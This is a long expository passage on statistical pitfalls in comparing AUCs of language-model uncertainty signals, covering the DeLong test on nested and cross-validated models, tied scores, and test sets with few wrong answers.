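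For years, medical researchers used the DeLong test to compare regression models with and without a new marker, and got puzzling results. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) cite an example in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, from a study of whether body mass index helps to predict high-grade prostate cancer. Body mass index was highly significant in the regression (p = 0.001), but adding it raised the AUC from 0.718 to 0.725, and the test of the two AUCs gave p = 0.6.

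To see which test was at fault, Vickers and colleagues simulated 500 patients with an established marker and a new one, 2,000 times per setting. They fitted logistic regressions with and without the new marker and applied the DeLong test to the fitted values. They also tested the new marker's coefficient directly, with a Wald test and a likelihood ratio test. These are the rejection rates at the 5 percent level when the two markers were uncorrelated and the established marker's mean differed by 0.3 standard deviations between sick and healthy patients:

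| Difference in means on the new marker | Likelihood ratio test | Wald test | DeLong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (useless) | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 17.9% | 17.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 59.5% | 59.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.3 | 90.5% | 90.3% | 35.9% |

The DeLong test's false positive rate never exceeded 0.6 percent in any of their settings with a useless marker, but the test also missed the most informative marker in nearly two thirds of samples.

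In *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*, Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012) found similar results in simulations that also used the same data for training and testing. Chen and colleagues report that Demler and colleagues advised against using the DeLong test to decide whether a new marker helps, but accepted its confidence interval for the difference in AUC once another test had shown that the marker matters.

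### How the leading terms cancel

The problem is clearest when one signal is a strictly increasing transform of the other, as the negative logarithm of the token probability is of one minus the token probability. Both signals rank the answers in the same order, so every answer has the same placement value under both. The difference between the AUCs and its standard error are then both zero, so z is 0/0. Depending on the software, the output may be an error message or a p-value of 1. The same happens when token probability is compared with a logistic regression that has it as the only input, as long as the coefficient has the expected sign.

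Nested models come close to this case when the larger model's extra input is useless. That input gets a small weight by chance, but the weight shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so the two models' signals rank the answers more and more alike.

Doyle-Connolly and Michael work out the consequences for signals that are weighted sums of inputs. Let w be the fitted weights and w\* the values they would approach with unlimited data. Let p\* and q\* be the ideal placement values of wrong and right answers under the weights w\*. Then

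sample AUC(w) − AUC(w\*) = (1/m) · Σᵢ [p\*(Xᵢ) − AUC(w\*)] + (1/n) · Σⱼ [q\*(Yⱼ) − AUC(w\*)] + AUC′(w\*) · (w − w\*) + remainder

The two averages are the ones that make an ordinary AUC approximately normal. The new third term is the slope of the true AUC with respect to the weights, multiplied by the error in the weights.

If the ingredient adds nothing, both signals have the same w\*, with a weight of zero on the ingredient. Each answer then has the same ideal placement value under both signals, so the averages cancel when we subtract one AUC from the other. The slope term usually disappears too, because w\* maximizes the AUC when the logistic regression is correctly specified, and the slope at a maximum is zero. Only the remainders are left, so the difference is degenerate.

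With N answers, the remainders shrink in proportion to 1/N. The DeLong standard error here shrinks at the same rate, because the two sets of placement values converge. Their ratio, z, therefore doesn't become normal as the sample grows. Michael, in *Inference on the Difference of AUCs Based on Fitted Values*, shows that the difference in AUCs, multiplied by N, approaches a combination of products of normal variables. *Inference for the difference in the area under the ROC curve* (2017) derives a weighted sum of chi-square variables for signals whose weights are chosen to maximize the AUC.

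Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011), in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, plotted the DeLong test's z statistic for 5,000 simulated data sets of 500 cases with a useless marker. The statistic had a mean of 0.353 and a variance of 0.232, whereas a standard normal variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The low variance explains why z almost never exceeded 1.96. In most of their settings, the test rejected the null hypothesis about once in 5,000 samples, and raising the sample size from 250 to 500 made no difference.

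The mean is above zero because the regression uses the test labels to set the sign of the ingredient's weight. A useless ingredient gets a positive weight if it happens to be higher for wrong answers and a negative weight if it is lower, so the AUC tends to rise in both cases. The same effect is large in a set of ten answers with four errors. If we assign random numbers to the answers and then choose whichever direction ranks the errors better, the average AUC is 0.66 instead of 0.5.

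A single ingredient makes the DeLong test too cautious, but a large probe makes it too lenient. A linear probe with 4,000 activations as inputs can normally separate 1,000 training answers perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its AUC on those answers is then 1, and a DeLong test against token probability would give a tiny p-value even though the probe has learned nothing useful.

### When the ingredient does help

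If the ingredient is informative, the two signals have different limits, the averages no longer cancel, and the gap is again approximately normal. The DeLong formula can still give the wrong standard error when signals are tested on the answers they were trained on, because it omits the slope term. Doyle-Connolly and Michael simulated true AUCs of 0.80 and 0.77 with a fitting method that wrongly assumed equal spread in the two classes. When the classes were equally common, nominal 95 percent DeLong intervals for the gap contained the true value in 92 to 96 percent of samples. With a nine-to-one imbalance, coverage was 80 to 82 percent in one design and 98 to 99 percent in another.

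A capable language model's answers typically have that imbalance, but the slope term may be negligible for a simple logistic regression. Doyle-Connolly and Michael also analysed 8,223 people from the Framingham Heart Study, of whom 7.5 percent developed coronary heart disease. When they dropped one risk factor at a time from a logistic regression, their corrected intervals for the loss of AUC were almost the same as DeLong's. The correction requires a formula for each case's effect on the fitted weights, and many modern classifiers have no such formula.

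### Testing the ingredient in the regression

Vickers and colleagues recommend testing the ingredient's coefficient instead of the AUCs. A new signal C can improve on an existing signal A only if C is related to errors among answers with the same value of A. In a logistic regression,

log [P(wrong) / P(right)] = β₀ + β₁ · A + β₂ · C

the null hypothesis is β₂ = 0. The Wald test divides the estimate of β₂ by its standard error. The likelihood ratio test compares how well the model fits with and without C.

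*Inference for the difference in the area under the ROC curve* cites a proof that the ingredient has no association with the outcome, given the existing inputs, exactly when the two ideal AUCs are equal. A significant coefficient therefore implies a difference in AUC, so a second test is redundant. Requiring both tests to be significant only lowers the chance of detecting a useful ingredient. Seshan and colleagues built a permutation test of the AUCs with correct error rates, but they recommend the Wald test because the two performed so similarly.

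Chen and colleagues dispute the claim by Vickers and colleagues that comparing AUCs has "vastly inferior statistical properties". They point out that the simulations broke the test's conditions, so they can't show that the AUC is a poor measure. They also found that the regression tests reject a true null hypothesis too often in small samples. With 15 existing markers, one useless new marker, and 30 sick and 60 healthy patients, the likelihood ratio test rejected in 10.3 percent of samples and the Wald test in 7.8 percent. With 480 patients in each group, the rates were 5.5 and 5.4 percent. An evaluator who combines many signals but has only 30 wrong answers should therefore distrust a p-value just below 0.05 from either test.

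The regression also doesn't measure how much the ranking improves. Body mass index had a p-value of 0.001 but added only 0.007 to the AUC. If an agreement score added that little, few people would generate twenty extra samples per answer to get it. It makes sense to test the coefficient on the training answers and then estimate the gap in AUC on new ones. For a probe with thousands of inputs, an ordinary Wald test isn't available, so the evaluator has to rely on new answers.

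Seshan and colleagues conclude that the DeLong test is invalid even on a separate validation sample, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues. The disagreement is probably about the null hypothesis. A fitted model gives even a useless ingredient some weight, which adds noise to the signal. Suppose a normally distributed signal is 1.2 standard deviations higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones, which gives an AUC of 0.802. Adding independent noise with a tenth of the signal's standard deviation lowers the AUC to 0.801, so the true AUCs of the two fitted signals are unequal. With a huge test set, the DeLong test would correctly detect that the model with the useless ingredient ranks errors slightly worse, but it would be the wrong test of whether the ingredient carries information.

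### Cross-validated scores

When labelled errors are scarce, setting aside a test set leaves too few for training. Many researchers use ten-fold cross-validation instead. They split the answers into ten equal folds and score each fold with a model trained on the other nine. The AUC of these out-of-fold scores is not inflated by testing a model on answers it was trained on.

However, the ten sets of scores come from ten different fitted models, so there is no single pair of fixed signals to compare. The DeLong formula also requires scores to be independent across answers. These scores are not, because any two of the models share eight ninths of their training answers, and each answer helps to train the nine models that score the other folds.

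Pooling the scores can even distort the AUC. In the ten-answer example, suppose we leave out one answer at a time and the predictor learns only the error rate of the other nine. When we leave out a wrong answer, three of the remaining nine are wrong, so the predictor gives it an uncertainty of 0.33. When we leave out a right answer, four of the nine are wrong, so it gets 0.44. Every right answer then ranks as more uncertain than every wrong one, and the AUC is 0. All the placement values are also 0, so the DeLong standard error is zero, and the AUC of 0 looks exact even though the predictor has learned nothing that separates right answers from wrong ones. Keeping the same error rate in every fold prevents this distortion. Computing the AUC within each fold and averaging avoids comparing scores from different models, but with 40 errors each fold would have only about four.

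Zeng and colleagues examined how often biomedical researchers overlook the dependence between folds. They searched for studies published between June 2020 and June 2025 in journals with an impact factor of at least 15, using a language model to help with screening and human raters to check it. Of 2,400 studies, 1,875 compared model performance, but 1,008 did not clearly report a test or a confidence interval for the comparison. Of the 210 that used a test based on cross-validation folds and described it clearly enough to assess, 204 (97 percent) used one that treats the folds as independent. Sharing code or data made no detectable difference.

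The most common choices were the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, applied to the ten differences in performance. If the correlation between folds is ρ, the t-test underestimates the variance of the mean difference by a factor of (1 + 9ρ)/(1 − ρ). Even when ρ is 0.1, this factor is 2.1, and a t-test at the 5 percent level rejects true equality about 15 percent of the time. Any correction has to assume something about ρ, because the spread of the ten differences depends on both ρ and their true variance, and a single cross-validation can't separate the two. The corrected resampled t-test assumes that ρ equals the share of cases in each test fold, which is 0.1 with ten folds. Zeng and colleagues consider this test a reasonable choice, although it still rejected true equality too often in some of their simulations.

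Zeng and colleagues found that the DeLong test gave more false positives than the t-test on forest-cover data. The rates were 21 percent for the DeLong test and 13 percent for the t-test, rising to 77 and 72 percent after thirty repetitions of the cross-validation. To get two equally good models, they made two copies of each sample, shuffled the same share of the training labels independently in each copy, and trained the same algorithm on both. They attribute the extra false positives to the DeLong test's use of individual cases, since cases in the same fold share a fitted model and may be more strongly correlated than the averages of different folds.

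Some of the 21 percent may reflect real differences between fitted models, because the shuffled labels differed between the two copies. Those rejections are false only as claims about the training procedure, but researchers who cross-validate usually want to make that kind of claim. Repeating the cross-validation makes the problem worse because it adds scores without adding cases, much like entering every answer in the test thirty times.

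Zeng and colleagues stress that an invalid test doesn't make a finding false. A large gap may still be significant under a better test, and cross-validated estimates of performance can be sound even when their p-values are invalid. They accept paired tests on a single held-out set, but advise against a single split for small samples because the result can depend heavily on which cases are in the test set.

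### A test against chance

An evaluator may also pool a probe's out-of-fold scores and test whether their AUC exceeds 0.5. This tests whether one signal carries any information about errors, and it doesn't compare two signals. Suppose one probe has an AUC of 0.62 and another has 0.58, each with a correctly estimated standard error of 0.05. The first is significantly better than chance (z = 2.4) and the second isn't (z = 1.6). If the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5, the difference of 0.04 also has a standard error of 0.05, so z is only 0.8 and p is about 0.42. There is little evidence that the first probe is better than the second, even though only the first is significantly better than chance.

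## What do tied scores do to the AUC and to the test?

A tie counts as half a correctly ranked pair. Ties are rare for token probabilities, which have many decimal places, but common for stated confidences. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-32B judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight values over the whole test set, SST-2, and more than half of its confidences were exactly 95. On three larger datasets, it never used more than twelve values. When asked for a number from 0 to 9 instead, the model mostly gave 8 or 9.

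Signals from repeated samples are coarse because an agreement score over K samples has at most K + 1 values. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew four samples and used the share of the most common label, which on a two-label task can only be 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Semantic entropy can have fewer distinct values than it appears to. One version, which Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) call histogram semantic entropy in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, depends only on the sizes of the clusters. Ten samples can produce 42 combinations of cluster sizes, but three pairs of these have the same entropy, so the signal has 39 possible values. For example, clusters of 4, 3 and 3 have the same entropy as clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1. Rounding error can make equal entropies differ in the last decimal place, so it is safer to round them before ranking. Another version weights each cluster by the probabilities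 of its sequences, which gives many more values. But if all ten samples mean the same thing, the entropy is zero in both versions, so those answers stay tied.

### A signal with two values

The effect of heavy ties is easiest to see in a signal with only two values, high and low. Let s be the share of wrong answers that have the high value (the sensitivity) and t the share of right answers that have the low value (the specificity).

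A wrong answer with the high value ranks above a share t of the right answers and ties with the rest, so its placement value is t + ½(1 − t) = ½(1 + t). A wrong answer with the low value ties with a share t and ranks below the rest, so its placement value is ½t. Averaging over the wrong answers gives

AUC = s · ½(1 + t) + (1 − s) · ½t = ½(s + t)

The AUC is therefore the mean of sensitivity and specificity. The two placement values are exactly ½ apart, so their sample variance is ¼ · s(1 − s) · m/(m − 1). The right answers work the same way, and the DeLong variance comes to

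Var(AUC) = ¼ · [s(1 − s)/(m − 1) + t(1 − t)/(n − 1)]

This is almost the textbook variance for the average of two independent proportions.

Published results allow a check. For each model in the medical licensing study, Bentegeac and colleagues give the shares of right and wrong answers whose stated confidence was above one threshold. For GPT-3.5 these were 95 and 91 percent, so t is 0.95 and s is 0.09. Its accuracy of 60.1 percent on 2,522 questions implies about 1,006 wrong answers and 1,516 right ones. The formula then gives an AUC of 0.52 with a standard error of 0.0053. The table compares the results with the published ones for three models, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

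| Model | Right answers above threshold | Wrong answers above threshold | AUC from the formula | Published AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 91% | 0.52 (0.51 to 0.53) | 0.52 (0.51 to 0.53) |
| Phi-3-Mini | 55% | 52% | 0.515 (0.495 to 0.535) | 0.51 (0.49 to 0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 26% | 0.70 (0.67 to 0.73) | 0.70 (0.67 to 0.73) |

A single threshold reproduces nearly the whole AUC and its confidence interval, although the models may have stated more than two confidence levels. With the GPT-3.5 rates, about 87 percent of all pairs are tied. In a large sample, having many ties doesn't by itself invalidate the standard error.

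### The exact variance

Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, give the exact variance of an AUC with ties. Let σ₁₀² and σ₀₁² be the variances of the ideal placement values of wrong and right answers, and let τ be the probability that a random wrong answer ties with a random right one. Then

Var(AUC) = [(n − 1) · σ₁₀² + (m − 1) · σ₀₁² + AUC(1 − AUC) − τ/4] / (mn)

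where AUC on the right-hand side is the true value. The last two terms are the variance of a single pair's score. Ties reduce it because a score of ½ is closer to the average than 0 and 1 are.

It follows from their results that the DeLong estimate is too high on average, by

[AUC(1 − AUC) − τ/4 − σ₁₀² − σ₀₁²] / (mn)

For a signal with two values, this bias is zero. Each pair's score is then the sum of one part that depends only on the wrong answer and one that depends only on the right answer, so these two parts account for all of its variance.

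Brunner and Konietschke also derive an estimator without the bias. In terms of placement values, it is

[(n/m) · Σᵢ (V₁₀(i) − AUC)² + (m/n) · Σⱼ (V₀₁(j) − AUC)² − AUC(1 − AUC) + τ/4] / [(m − 1)(n − 1)]

with the observed AUC and the observed share of tied pairs. In the ten-answer example, 10 of signal B's 24 pairs are ties. The unbiased estimate for B is 0.0351, and the DeLong estimate is 0.0358. For signal A, which has no ties, the two estimates are further apart, at 0.0167 and 0.0208.

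Formulas for data without ties are less reliable when scores are tied. Leaving out τ/4 would lower the estimate for signal B to 0.0281. Brunner and Konietschke show that one older estimator can even become negative when computed from the averaged ranks of tied answers.

Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, proves that the AUC with half credit for ties is still approximately normal in large samples. The variance has the same form as without ties, except that the placement values include the half credit, as DeLong's do. Grendár also offers an R package with a small-sample variance estimator described as exactly unbiased. That description looks wrong, because the derivation omits a term in Brunner and Konietschke's that accounts for comparing all the wrong answers with the same right ones. For signal A, Grendár's estimator gives 0.0144 instead of 0.0167,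 but the difference disappears as the sample grows.

### Large samples that depend on a few answers

If a model's stated confidence is the same for every answer, every placement value is ½ and the variance of the AUC is zero. The DeLong test can still compare this signal with a second one, but it then tests only whether the second signal's AUC differs from 0.5.

A nearly constant signal is more misleading, because the software returns an ordinary-looking p-value. Suppose a model gets 100 answers wrong and 900 right, and states 95 percent confidence in all of them except five right answers, for which it states 80 percent. The AUC is 0.4972. The wrong answers all have the same placement value, so they add nothing to the variance, and the standard error is only 0.0012. A DeLong test against a constant signal gives z = −2.24 and p ≈ 0.025, which suggests that the stated confidence ranks answers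 worse than chance. But five answers picked at random would all be right 59 percent of the time. The normal approximation fails because only five of the 1,000 answers differ from the rest.

Two coarse signals can cause the same problem if they nearly always agree. Suppose two signals, each with two possible values, are scored on 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers. They agree on all the right answers and on all but eight of the wrong ones. Of those eight, signal A gives the high value to seven and signal B gives it to the other one. The AUC gap is ½ · (7 − 1)/1,000 = 0.003, and the DeLong test gives z = 2.12 and p ≈ 0.03.

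The 1,992 answers on which the signals agree provide almost no evidence about which is better. McNemar's test, which compares two yes-or-no classifications of the same cases, uses only the cases where they differ. If each of the other eight answers were equally likely to favour either signal, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur 7 percent of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.07, about twice the DeLong test's. With hundreds of disagreements, the two tests would give almost the same result here. An evaluator comparing coarse signals should therefore report how many wrong and how many right answers the signals classify differently.

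### Ties broken by file order

Some software sorts the answers by uncertainty and treats every position in the list as a separate threshold. Tied answers then stay in whatever order the sort left them, which is often their order in the file.

Breaking ties by file order can change an AUC drastically. Signal B ranks 10 of the 24 pairs correctly and ties on another 10. With half credit for ties, its AUC is 15/24, or 0.625. If the file lists the wrong answers first and the program keeps that order within ties, all ten ties count as correct and the AUC rises to 0.833, the same as signal A's. If the right answers come first, all ten count as mistakes and the AUC falls to 0.417. With the GPT-3.5 rates from the medical licensing study, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.95, depending only on the order of the file.

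A program that counts only strict wins, as formulas for continuous data do, always gives the lower of these figures. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the AUC as the probability that a right answer falls in a higher confidence bin than a wrong one, and doesn't mention ties. A literal implementation of that description would wrongly give ties no credit, but Hager and colleagues used a standard library that gives them half credit.

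Breaking ties at random removes the dependence on file order and on average gives the same AUC as half credit, but it adds noise. With 100 wrong and 900 right answers, the AUC of a constant signal would vary across random orders with a standard deviation of 0.03, while half credit would give exactly 0.5. Evaluators can check their software by giving it a constant signal, which should score 0.5, and by shuffling the rows, which should not change the results.

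### How merging values can raise the AUC

Replacing two values of a signal with one raises the AUC if the two values were in the wrong order.

If signal B gave r6 an uncertainty of 0.10 instead of 0.05, one of the four answers at 0.10 would be wrong (25 percent), compared with two of the five at 0.05 (40 percent). The more uncertain answers would have the lower error rate, and the AUC would be 0.563. Three of the nine pairs between the two values would be ordered correctly and six incorrectly, for a total of 3 points. Merging the values would turn all nine into ties worth half a point each, for a total of 4.5 points, and raise the AUC to 0.625.

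Recalibration, which turns a model's confidences into accurate probabilities, can create tied scores. Platt scaling passes the confidence through a logistic curve, which preserves the order and the AUC as long as the curve rises. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Wherever a higher confidence goes with lower accuracy in the fitting data, it merges neighbouring values into a single score until accuracy no longer falls as confidence rises.

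Hayes and colleagues applied both methods to stated confidence. The AUC was 0.610 before recalibration, 0.610 after Platt scaling and 0.644 after isotonic regression. Most of the gain came from one of the three language models, Qwen3.5, for which isotonic regression raised the AUC from 0.569 to 0.659. The AUC rose only from 0.645 to 0.647 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.637 to 0.646 for GPT-5.2.

Part of this gain may be an artefact of the fitting. Hayes and colleagues describe fitting these methods on half of the data, but they report AUCs for all 1,953 responses, so some of the scored responses may have helped determine which values were merged. On the data used for fitting, isotonic regression can never lower the AUC, because it also removes disorder that arose by chance. It replaces the ROC curve with its convex hull, which runs in straight lines over any dents. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is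 More Informative than the ROC Plot* describes the hull as an estimate of a classifier's best possible performance.

On new answers, isotonic regression can raise or lower the AUC. In another experiment, Hayes and colleagues recalibrated the scores of their predictor, Pinocchio, using 100 labelled responses per language model, and evaluated the result on the remaining responses. Platt scaling left the average AUC at 0.874, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.866. Pinocchio's scores were already well ordered, so most of the pairs that isotonic regression tied had been ranked correctly, and each of these dropped from a full point to half a point. A DeLong test between a signal and its isotonic version therefore needs answers that were not used for fitting, like any other test of a trained signal.

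### Straight lines or steps

When a signal has few distinct values, its ROC curve has few points, and much of the area lies under the lines that connect them. For a signal with two values, the curve runs straight from the bottom left corner to one point and from there to the top right corner. No threshold produces the operating points between the ends of those lines. Merdjanovska and colleagues object to crediting signals for such points on a related curve, and accounting for this changes which signal looks best.

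The accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the answers a system keeps against the share it rejects, with the least confident rejected first. On SST-2, rejecting the 205 least confident answers gave an accuracy of 97.9 percent. The next possible threshold rejected 345 answers and gave 98.7 percent. To guarantee at least 98 percent accuracy, a user would have to reject about 40 percent of the answers instead of 24 percent. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the two points, as if accuracy rose gradually, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at 97.9 percent until the next threshold.

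The first two columns of numbers in this table give the area under the accuracy-rejection curve for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four datasets. The last gives the AUC:

| Signal | Linear | Stepwise | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 |
| Mean stated confidence over four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 |
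| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 |

The agreement score falls from first place to last when the interpolation changes. Token probability has so few ties that its AUC stays the same.

Merdjanovska and colleagues are right that linear interpolation is misleading here. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system rejects everything. A straight line from the last real threshold to that endpoint can therefore add a large area that doesn't reflect the quality of the signal. Random confidences had a stepwise area of 0.652, roughly the average accuracy. A constant signal would have about the same stepwise area, but its linear area would be 0.826, because the line would rise from 0.652 to 1. That is higher than the linear area of any of the five real signals.

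However, this argument doesn't apply to the ROC curve. Merdjanovska and colleagues say that stepwise interpolation is the default for the AUC, citing a 2020 paper by John Muschelli on the AUC of binary predictors. But scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, joins the points with straight lines. In Debian's copy of its code, *_ranking.py*, the AUC function relies on a general area function that uses the trapezoidal rule. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* likewise describes diagonal lines where scores are tied. The claim does hold for precision-recall curves. According to watex's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*, a copy of a newer version, scikit-learn's average precision uses no interpolation because straight lines "can be too optimistic". The mistake doesn't affect the AUCs in the table, which already rank the agreement score last.

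A straight line across a tied group on the ROC curve matches the average result of breaking the ties at random. If a system flags a random half of the group, it will on average flag half of the group's wrong answers and half of its right ones. Both axes of the ROC curve are shares of fixed totals, so the average result lies halfway along the line. On the accuracy-rejection curve, accuracy is a share of the answers kept, and that number changes with every rejection. Random rejection within a tied group therefore doesn't follow the straight line between the group's endpoints, and within the most confident group it doesn't raise accuracy on average.

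A stepwise ROC curve would also make the AUC hard to interpret. For a signal with two values, the area under the steps is s · t, the share of strict wins. A signal that flags half of all answers at random would score 0.25, while random numbers with many decimal places would score about 0.5, although the two are equally useless. The DeLong test would no longer apply, because its placement values average to the area that gives half credit for ties.

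Users can also reach the points on the diagonals by choosing at random among tied answers. In the SST-2 example, 140 answers lie between the two thresholds, and about 95 percent of them were right, judging by the published figures. Rejecting about two dozen of these at random would bring the accuracy of the remaining answers to 98 percent on average, with about 26 percent of all answers rejected. That may be acceptable for choosing which reviews to check by hand, but a hospital might reasonably refuse to treat two patients differently by lot when the model stated the same confidence for both. For users who can't choose at random, sensitivity and specificity at each available threshold are more informative than the AUC.

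### Finer signals and equal bins

Another way to deal with ties is to get a finer signal from the same output. When a model writes "95", it also computes a probability for every digit it could have written in each position. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these to compute an expected confidence:

Σ 10d · P(first digit = d) + Σ d · P(second digit = d)

Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The signal is then 63 + 24 + 4 = 91. The second digit depends on the first, but the formula treats them as independent because an exact calculation would require running the model again for each possible first digit.

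The digit method produced between 630 and 2,227 distinct values per dataset, while plain stated confidence had at most twelve. The stepwise accuracy-rejection area rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but the AUC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The finer signal gives many more thresholds but ranks the answers only slightly better. On SST-2, it had to reject 28.1 percent of answers to reach 98 percent accuracy, which is no better than rejecting at random within the tied group, where roughly 26 percent would be needed on average. Asking for two guesses gave a higher AUC (0.689), even though 93 percent of the resulting confidences fell on the five most common values. The digit method also requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

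Ciosek and colleagues make semantic entropy finer in a similar way. With one sample, histogram semantic entropy is zero for every question, so all the scores are tied. Their estimator also uses the probability of the sampled sequence, because a meaning must be at least as probable as the sequences known to express it. The estimate can then differ between questions even with one sample. They report that their estimator needs 59 percent as many samples as an earlier version of semantic entropy to reach the same AUC.

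Evaluators can instead make every signal equally coarse. Hager and colleagues trained models to state one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", and sorted the continuous comparison signals into five bins before computing the AUC. This tests whether a signal has a higher AUC only because it has more distinct values. But binning also discards detail that a user could keep in deployment, so the unbinned AUC is still the better guide for choosing a signal.

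Bentegeac and colleagues report the rates at each signal's best threshold, which allows a rough version of this comparison with just two bins. For GPT-4o, token probability has an AUC of 0.87 on its full scale and ½(0.87 + 0.79) = 0.83 when cut at its best threshold. Stated confidence has an AUC of 0.70 either way. The gap shrinks from 0.17 to 0.13, so most of token probability's advantage isn't due to its finer scale. For GPT-3.5, the gap shrinks from 0.18 to about 0.13. The two-bin AUCs are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same answers they used to calculate the rates. This probably helps token probability more, since it has more thresholds to choose from.

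The position of the bin edges matters too. Token probabilities in that study were mostly above 0.9, so five equal-width bins would put most answers in the top bin and create the ties that the comparison is supposed to equalize. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this for token probability, but they can't split the many answers for which a model stated exactly 95 percent.

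## How many wrong answers does the test need?

A capable model may get only a handful of a thousand questions wrong. The comparison of two uncertainty signals then depends mostly on those few errors, despite the large test set. The DeLong test's standard error is unreliable or undefined when there are very few errors. It is usually sound with a few dozen, but the test still fails to detect most differences of realistic size.

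### The smaller class governs precision

The DeLong variance is the sum of two parts, one divided by the number of wrong answers and one by the number of right answers. Adding right answers shrinks only the second part. Evaluators can work out how much this matters before collecting any data, with a formula that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982 for the standard error of a single AUC:

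SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

A is the true AUC. Q₁ is the probability that two random wrong answers both have higher uncertainty than a random right one, and Q₂ is the probability that a random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than two random right ones. Q₂ − A² and Q₁ − A² are the variances of the ideal placement values of wrong and right answers, so this is Brunner and Konietschke's exact variance without the term for ties. Hanley and McNeil assumed exponentially distributed scores, which gives Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The formula then needs only the AUC and the two class sizes. For an AUC of 0.80:

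| Wrong answers | Right answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 | 0.091 |
| 9 | 900 | 0.089 |
| 90 | 900 | 0.029 |

Having ten times as many right answers barely reduces the standard error, which would not fall below 0.089 even with an unlimited number, while having ten times as many wrong answers cuts it to a third. If a model gets nearly everything wrong, right answers are the scarce class and limit precision in the same way.

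Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, object that the exponential assumption behind the Hanley-McNeil figure may not hold. They also cite an upper limit of A(1 − A)/min(m, n) on the variance for any continuous scores, where A is the AUC and m and n are the numbers of right and wrong answers. With nine wrong answers and an AUC of 0.80, the standard error can be as high as 0.133. A signal comes close to this limit if it ranks four fifths of the errors above every right answer and the rest below every right answer. Language models make some errors with complete confidence, so the Hanley-McNeil figure can be too optimistic.

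Cortes and Mohri find the upper limit too loose to be useful. They compared the Hanley-McNeil standard error with one computed from the data on six datasets. The formula gave 0.016 on one dataset, compared with 0.009 from the data, and 0.027 on another, compared with 0.044. Four of their six data-based values exceed the theoretical maximum, which casts some doubt on the comparison. The Hanley-McNeil formula is best kept for planning, since placement values give a better estimate once the data are collected.

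### No errors, one error and perfect separation

If the model makes no errors, there are no pairs of a wrong and a right answer, and the AUC is undefined. This can easily happen when an evaluator divides a benchmark into small parts. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested methods for detecting false answers on four small models, with 50 questions in each of three domains. The error rate in one domain was 37 times that in another. Since no rate can exceed 100 percent, the lower rate was at most 2.7 percent, which is at most five errors in that domain's 200 answers, or an average of little more than one per model.

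With a single wrong answer, the AUC equals that answer's placement value, but the DeLong variance is undefined because its divisor is m − 1, where m is the number of wrong answers. Dividing by m instead gives a misleadingly small variance. A single value has no spread around its own mean, so the wrong answers' contribution is counted as zero, although nearly all the uncertainty comes from them. With two wrong answers, the estimated contribution is also zero whenever both have the same difference in placement value between the two signals.

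Perfect separation, where a signal ranks every wrong answer above every right one, is harder to notice. All placement values are then 1, the estimated variance is zero, and the 95 percent interval runs from 1 to 1. For example, a signal might rank nine in ten errors above every right answer and scatter the others at random among the right answers, giving it a true AUC of 0.95. In a test set with five errors, there is a 59 percent chance that all five rank above every right answer, making the estimated AUC exactly 1. If two signals both separate the classes perfectly, the test statistic is 0/0. If only one does, the test still produces a p-value, but it treats that signal's AUC as known without error.

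### Ninety-nine trivia questions

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* had nine errors for its DeepSeek model and eight for Sonnet, after an audit of the labels. Besides stated confidence and P(True), it tested an agreement score based on three extra samples, and the plain average of stated confidence and agreement:

| Signal | AUC for DeepSeek | AUC for Sonnet |
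|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement score | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

If one of DeepSeek's nine errors moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC would fall by 1/9, or 0.111, which is three times the AUC gap between stated confidence and P(True).

A few errors also explain the agreement score's low AUC. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer. These four had the lowest possible uncertainty, so at best they tied with right answers, and none could have a placement value above ½. Even if the other five errors ranked above every right answer, the AUC could be no higher than (5 + 4 × ½)/9 = 0.778. It was actually 0.765. With two such errors instead of four, the maximum would have been 0.889. The researchers conclude that repeated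 samples often share a misconception. This is plausible, and these four cases illustrate it, but four out of nine is a very rough estimate of how often it happens.

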